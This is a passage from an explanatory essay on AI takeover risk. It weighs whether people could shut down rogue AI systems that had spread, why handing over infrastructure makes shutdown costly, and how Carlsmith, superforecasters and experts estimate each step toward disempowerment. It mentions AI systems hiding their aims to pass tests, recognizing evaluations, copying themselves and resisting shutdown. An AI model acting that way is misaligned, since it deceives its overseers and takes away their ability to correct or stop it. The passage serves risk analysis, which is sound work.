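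This criticism of the later checkpoints is strong if the AI is a true superintelligence. It is weaker if the AI is only somewhat better than people at some dangerous tasks, because keeping such a system away from weapons and power stations could still prevent a takeover.

The checkpoints also needn't come in that order. People are already automating vehicles, laboratories and parts of their armies, although nobody has built a superintelligence. They can therefore make many decisions about physical control while they are still more powerful than AI systems. These decisions require less cooperation than a ban on superintelligence, because a country can keep human operators in its power stations whatever other countries do. Keeping them may cost more, and a country at war might not be able to afford the extra expense.

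In its essay, MIRI accepts that people could stop, but argues that optimists confuse what could happen with what they should expect. Hackers could choose to leave a bank alone, but no bank relies on that. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered turning off the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honor. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute. Shutting down AI everywhere would be far more expensive and would require rival countries to believe in the same threat at the same time.

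People have sometimes done better when the threat was obvious. Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan had shut down all its nuclear reactors, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. In the spring of 2020, governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks to slow the spread of Covid-19. These cases show that people will accept enormous economic costs, which counts against MIRI's pessimism. But in each case a disaster had already begun, and governments were still able to respond. A capable AI system planning a takeover would have strong reason to avoid giving such a clear warning.

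### Could people shut down a system that had spread?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND explored a late response. Participants played senior officials advising the American president during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. After a week of game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's computer networks. The agents controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems.

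Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible at that point. They wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan to find and shut down the affected machines, and said the United States had not prepared such a plan. They also needed to know quickly who was responsible, because a response that made sense against China could be useless against a rogue AI. The exercises suggest that officials would be deciding what to do for the first time during such a crisis. They don't show how likely the crisis is, because the scenario assumed that the agents had spread.

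Axios also reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so people can't shut them down by unplugging one machine. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with one AI monitoring the reasoning of others. This may be the only way to react fast enough, but it gives AI control over emergency shutdowns. It will also work less well if the reasoning of new models keeps getting harder to monitor.

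*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI that would fight the rogue system. The first two would also disable services that people depend on.

It would be better to protect those services in advance. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which is optimistic about designing safeguards for American infrastructure against attacks by a superintelligence. Stronger defenses would also help against human attackers, so they are worth having even if a takeover is unlikely. However, they protect best against a system that has to break in, and would do little to stop one that people have already given access.

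### Why is a handover costly to undo?

MIRI's essay gives the example of a hospital that starts using AI and saves 200 lives a week instead of 100. Going back to the old methods would restore a standard that everyone recently accepted, but it would now look like letting 100 patients die every week. Each improvement makes switching the system off harder to justify.

Suppose that a shutdown would cost C lives, and that leaving a misaligned system running would cost L. If p is the probability that the system is misaligned, a shutdown saves lives on average when

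p > C/L

Suppose a country's AI could cause a million deaths, and shutting it down would cause 1,000. The shutdown is worthwhile if the probability that the AI will cause those million deaths exceeds 0.1%. If the country comes to depend on the AI so much that a shutdown would cause 100,000 deaths, that probability has to exceed 10%. Officials would then need far stronger evidence to justify a shutdown, and such evidence is hard to get about systems that nobody fully understands. The deaths from a shutdown would also be certain and easy to blame on whoever ordered it, whereas nobody could prove that the shutdown had prevented a disaster.

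Even short interruptions to essential services can kill. MIRI cites the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, which affected about 50 million people and may have caused as many as 90 deaths. The 2021 Texas power failures killed 246 people by the state's count and about 700 by the estimate MIRI uses.

A shutdown becomes even more damaging as people lose the ability to do the work themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss to begin before AI takes over a job, because few people will spend years training for work they expect a machine to do. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that if robots take over repair work, there may be too few trained people to restore services after an attack. They also warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under hostile control. They recommend building robots for specialized jobs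 where possible, to limit what an attacker could do with them.

The hospital example makes the choice look starker than it usually is, because it compares the newest AI with no AI at all. A hospital that distrusted its latest model could often go back to the previous one and lose only the most recent improvement. If the older model saved 190 lives a week, switching to it would mean 10 more deaths a week instead of 100. A grid operator could fall back on a narrow system that engineers had tested for years. This works only if the owner has kept the older system ready for use and it doesn't have the newer one's flaw. Two models from the same developer might well have the same flaw, so the safest replacement may be a less capable system that somebody else built.

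## Which steps do experts and forecasters dispute most?

Two people can both think a takeover is unlikely, but for different reasons. One may think AI will never be capable enough, and the other that people will stop it in time. Some researchers have therefore asked for a probability for each step of the argument, or traced disagreements to the underlying claims.

### How likely did Carlsmith think each premise was?

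In 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true. He called the numbers unstable and subjective, and they are now old forecasts. They are still useful for showing how the chain behaves. Their product is his estimate of the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

The last column of the table shows what the answer would be if one premise were certain and the other five stayed the same.

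| Premise | Probability | Answer if certain |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful, planning AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 8% |
| Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 6% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 13% |
| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 8% |
| It grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 13% |
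| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The estimated risk depends most on how difficult alignment is and whether serious damage would grow into disempowerment. If alignment were certain to be difficult and serious damage were certain to grow into disempowerment, the estimate would be 32%.

Carlsmith doubted the alignment premise partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. An AI system might hide its aims to pass the tests, but he thought this would require fairly specific incentives, and that people would be looking out for it. Testing is less reassuring now that models often recognize when they are being tested. He doubted the disempowerment premise because disempowerment is far worse than a trillion dollars of damage, which is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He thought the world might well respond before things got much worse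 than that.

Someone who thinks that the AI of 2026 has settled the first two premises could set both to 1, which gives about 10% if the other probabilities stay the same. But the estimate for the alignment premise should probably rise too, because powerful AI in the 2020s leaves much less time to work on alignment than powerful AI in the 2060s.

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the estimate ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Given this variation, the exact figure matters less than which premises raise or lower it.

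### Where did superforecasters disagree with him?

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's argument and judge the same premises. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the project, and he published the results in 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their judgments. The table gives the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023.

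| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI becomes possible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps combined. Their medians for those steps multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. They were much more optimistic about what would happen once people started using dangerous systems. The widest gap was over disempowerment, which they thought eight times less likely than he did, even if AI had already caused a trillion dollars in damage. They also disagreed widely among themselves, with individual answers on disempowerment ranging from about zero to 70% before the group discussion.

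The gap on the final premise is less informative because that premise is largely a value judgment. Carlsmith gives this as a reason not to defer to the forecasters on it.

He moved only somewhat toward their overall view. Their written arguments mostly didn't persuade him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. That uncertainty is a fair reason to be cautious about their numbers, and equally about his own.

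The superforecasters' optimism was partly about timing. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their estimate for a catastrophe by 2070, although the two sets of questions defined advanced AI differently.

### Does multiplying the steps make the risk look too small?

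In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares says that Carlsmith's 5% estimate is "much too low". He objects that the argument treats disaster as requiring a series of events, when it might come by many routes. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped write *AI 2027*, makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith asks how people might fail to avoid a catastrophe, but Lifland would rather ask how they might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

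A risk estimate can depend heavily on whether the forecaster starts by listing what must go right or what must go wrong. Suppose that lasting safety requires five things to go right, such as developers solving alignment and every major company using the solution. If each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five go right is only 59%, which leaves a 41% risk. Someone who starts from a list of things that must go wrong could easily arrive at a much lower figure without noticing that the two estimates conflict.

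People may also be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain. If a forecaster never goes above 90%, six practically certain premises will get a combined probability of at most 53%, and ten will get at most 35%, so splitting the same argument into more steps lowers the answer. Forecasters may also treat the steps as more independent than they are, a problem that also arose with Steckler's list of obstacles.

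Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible and that his six premises don't cover every route. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for the missing routes, such as somebody building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. But he replies in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that refusing to divide a claim can hide how many things have to be true. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

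The superforecasters' final medians for the individual steps multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked about the whole argument directly, which fits the objection. Their earlier, separate answers don't fit it, because those medians multiply to 0.9% while the direct median was 0.3%. The product of the medians can differ from the direct median because a different person may be in the middle on each question. The exercise therefore doesn't show a consistent bias in either direction.

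A chain of events can also make people overestimate a risk, because a detailed story is easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, for any reason. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways a break could come about.

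Something similar may affect surveys about AI. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One group's median estimate was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. A different group gave a median of 10% when asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

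Carlsmith has a related doubt about his own argument, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go". He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI are unusually worried about it.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer if those probabilities are right, but people estimate them poorly and can guess too high or too low. If someone estimates the chance of disaster from the steps that lead to it, then the chance of safety from the steps that lead to that, and the two answers are inconsistent, one of them needs more thought.

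### What separates worried experts from skeptics?

The Forecasting Research Institute has found large disagreements between superforecasters and specialists. In its 2022 tournament, described by Hadshar and the institute, 169 people forecast catastrophic risks. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI specialists.

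The institute then spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to find out why such groups disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes how 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts read background material, debated online and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

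Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, so doubt about AI's cognitive abilities doesn't explain their disagreement either. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force that shapes the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

Four disagreements accounted for much of the gap:

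- how long it will take AI to go far beyond people in all relevant fields
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

Some skeptics also thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many uncommon tasks would still require people. Like Lee's doubts, these concern the step from thinking to physical power.

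The institute counted only extinction or an almost permanent collapse of the population or economy as an existential catastrophe. Low estimates of that risk are therefore weaker evidence against takeover, and the same limit applies to RAND's study of extinction. When the two groups estimated the chance of a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, their medians were much closer, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the worried group.

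The participants looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and would bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but even that was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The skeptics put little weight on theoretical arguments with many steps but were more willing to change their minds after demonstrations. The hacking incidents of 2026 come closer to such a demonstration than anything the groups had in 2023, though it is much easier for an AI to hack into a company's computers than to survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

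The remaining gap seems to come from broader expectations about the world. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Neither comparison settles which past events AI most resembles, which may be why weeks of discussion changed so little.

AI researchers, executives and other experts are split in a similar way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts their public statements into three broad views. One group expects superintelligence to give whoever builds it first overwhelming power over everyone else. Another also expects superintelligence but thinks people will lose control of it. The third expects AI to take over many jobs without transforming civilization so completely. The first two groups mainly disagree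 about whether developers can keep control, while the third doubts that AI will become so powerful.

### Which claims do people argue about?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's views into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises, and a third model combined the results. Two people checked the work for a sample of thirty speakers.

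The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. For each of the 9,182 pairs, they used the models to check whether the conclusions conflicted and which premises caused the conflict. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if another disagreement were resolved.

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
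|---|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 29% | 40% |
| What will happen | 11% | 26% |
| What is true now | 39% | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 17% | 11% |
| What a word means | 5% | 4% |

Two thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, although claims of these kinds made up only about two fifths of the premises. Guests seldom disagreed about values. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects defensive AI to work against hostile AI as a spam filter works against spam. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from ordinary security failures but would get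 no second chance after an existential one.

This is encouraging, because evidence can in principle settle claims about causes and forecasts. But the Forecasting Research Institute's participants also disagreed mainly about such claims, and eight weeks of discussion barely changed their views. The most important evidence may arrive too late to use.

Koçak and colleagues also sorted the arguments about existential risk by subject. The largest group, with 64 chains of reasoning, concerned whether people can control AI systems' goals and behavior. Another 56 concerned how quickly decisive abilities could emerge. Only four optimistic chains relied mainly on physical limits or on AI's need for human infrastructure, and only one pessimistic chain was mainly about military robots. The guests may have thought these matters obvious, or Fridman may rarely have asked about them. His podcast often interviews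 scientists and technology executives, so these counts are a poor guide to the views of generals or power engineers.

### Have the disagreements moved since 2023?

None of these studies surveyed the same people with the same questions in both 2023 and 2026, so the evidence for a shift is indirect. In the podcast study, which combines eight years of interviews, the optimists' most common argument about existential risk was that there is no credible path to superintelligence any time soon. Ten speakers made this argument, pointing out that progress was narrow and gradual. The mathematical results of 2026 and METR's evidence that progress has become faster make it harder to defend.

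Recent critics tend to dispute the later steps of the argument. Lee and Steckler mainly doubt that superhuman AI would gain enough physical power, and much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns slow adoption and human control. These few prominent writers are not a representative sample, but their focus resembles that of the superforecasters, who in 2023 already thought powerful AI likely and mainly doubted that it would disempower humanity.

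People who expect powerful AI still disagree about how difficult alignment is, but they now also have a major disagreement about whether such a system could turn its abilities into lasting control. That depends partly on what people let it run.

### Has anyone asked forecasters about the handover?

None of these surveys gives a separate probability that people will hand AI systems decisive control of factories, power grids or weapons. Carlsmith's premises don't treat this handover as a separate step, so the superforecasters who judged them didn't estimate its probability separately. Bales does treat it as a separate step, but in a philosophical analysis rather than a survey.

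In the first round of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. This forecast covers one handover of physical control to narrow systems. It doesn't show whether the experts expect general-purpose models to run power stations, or whether they think people could take control back.

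Without a separate question, it is hard to tell what a low estimate means. Let h be the probability that people hand over decisive physical control, a the chance that power-seeking AI then disempowers them, and b the chance that it does so without a handover. The overall chance of disempowerment is

h × a + (1 − h) × b

The superforecasters' median of 5% could reflect very different beliefs. One forecaster might think a handover only 10% likely, but put the chance of disempowerment at 50% if it happens and zero if it doesn't. Another might think a handover 90% likely, but put the chance of disempowerment at 5% either way. Both would answer 5%. If their country then handed control of its army and power grid to AI, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 50% and the second's would stay at 5%.
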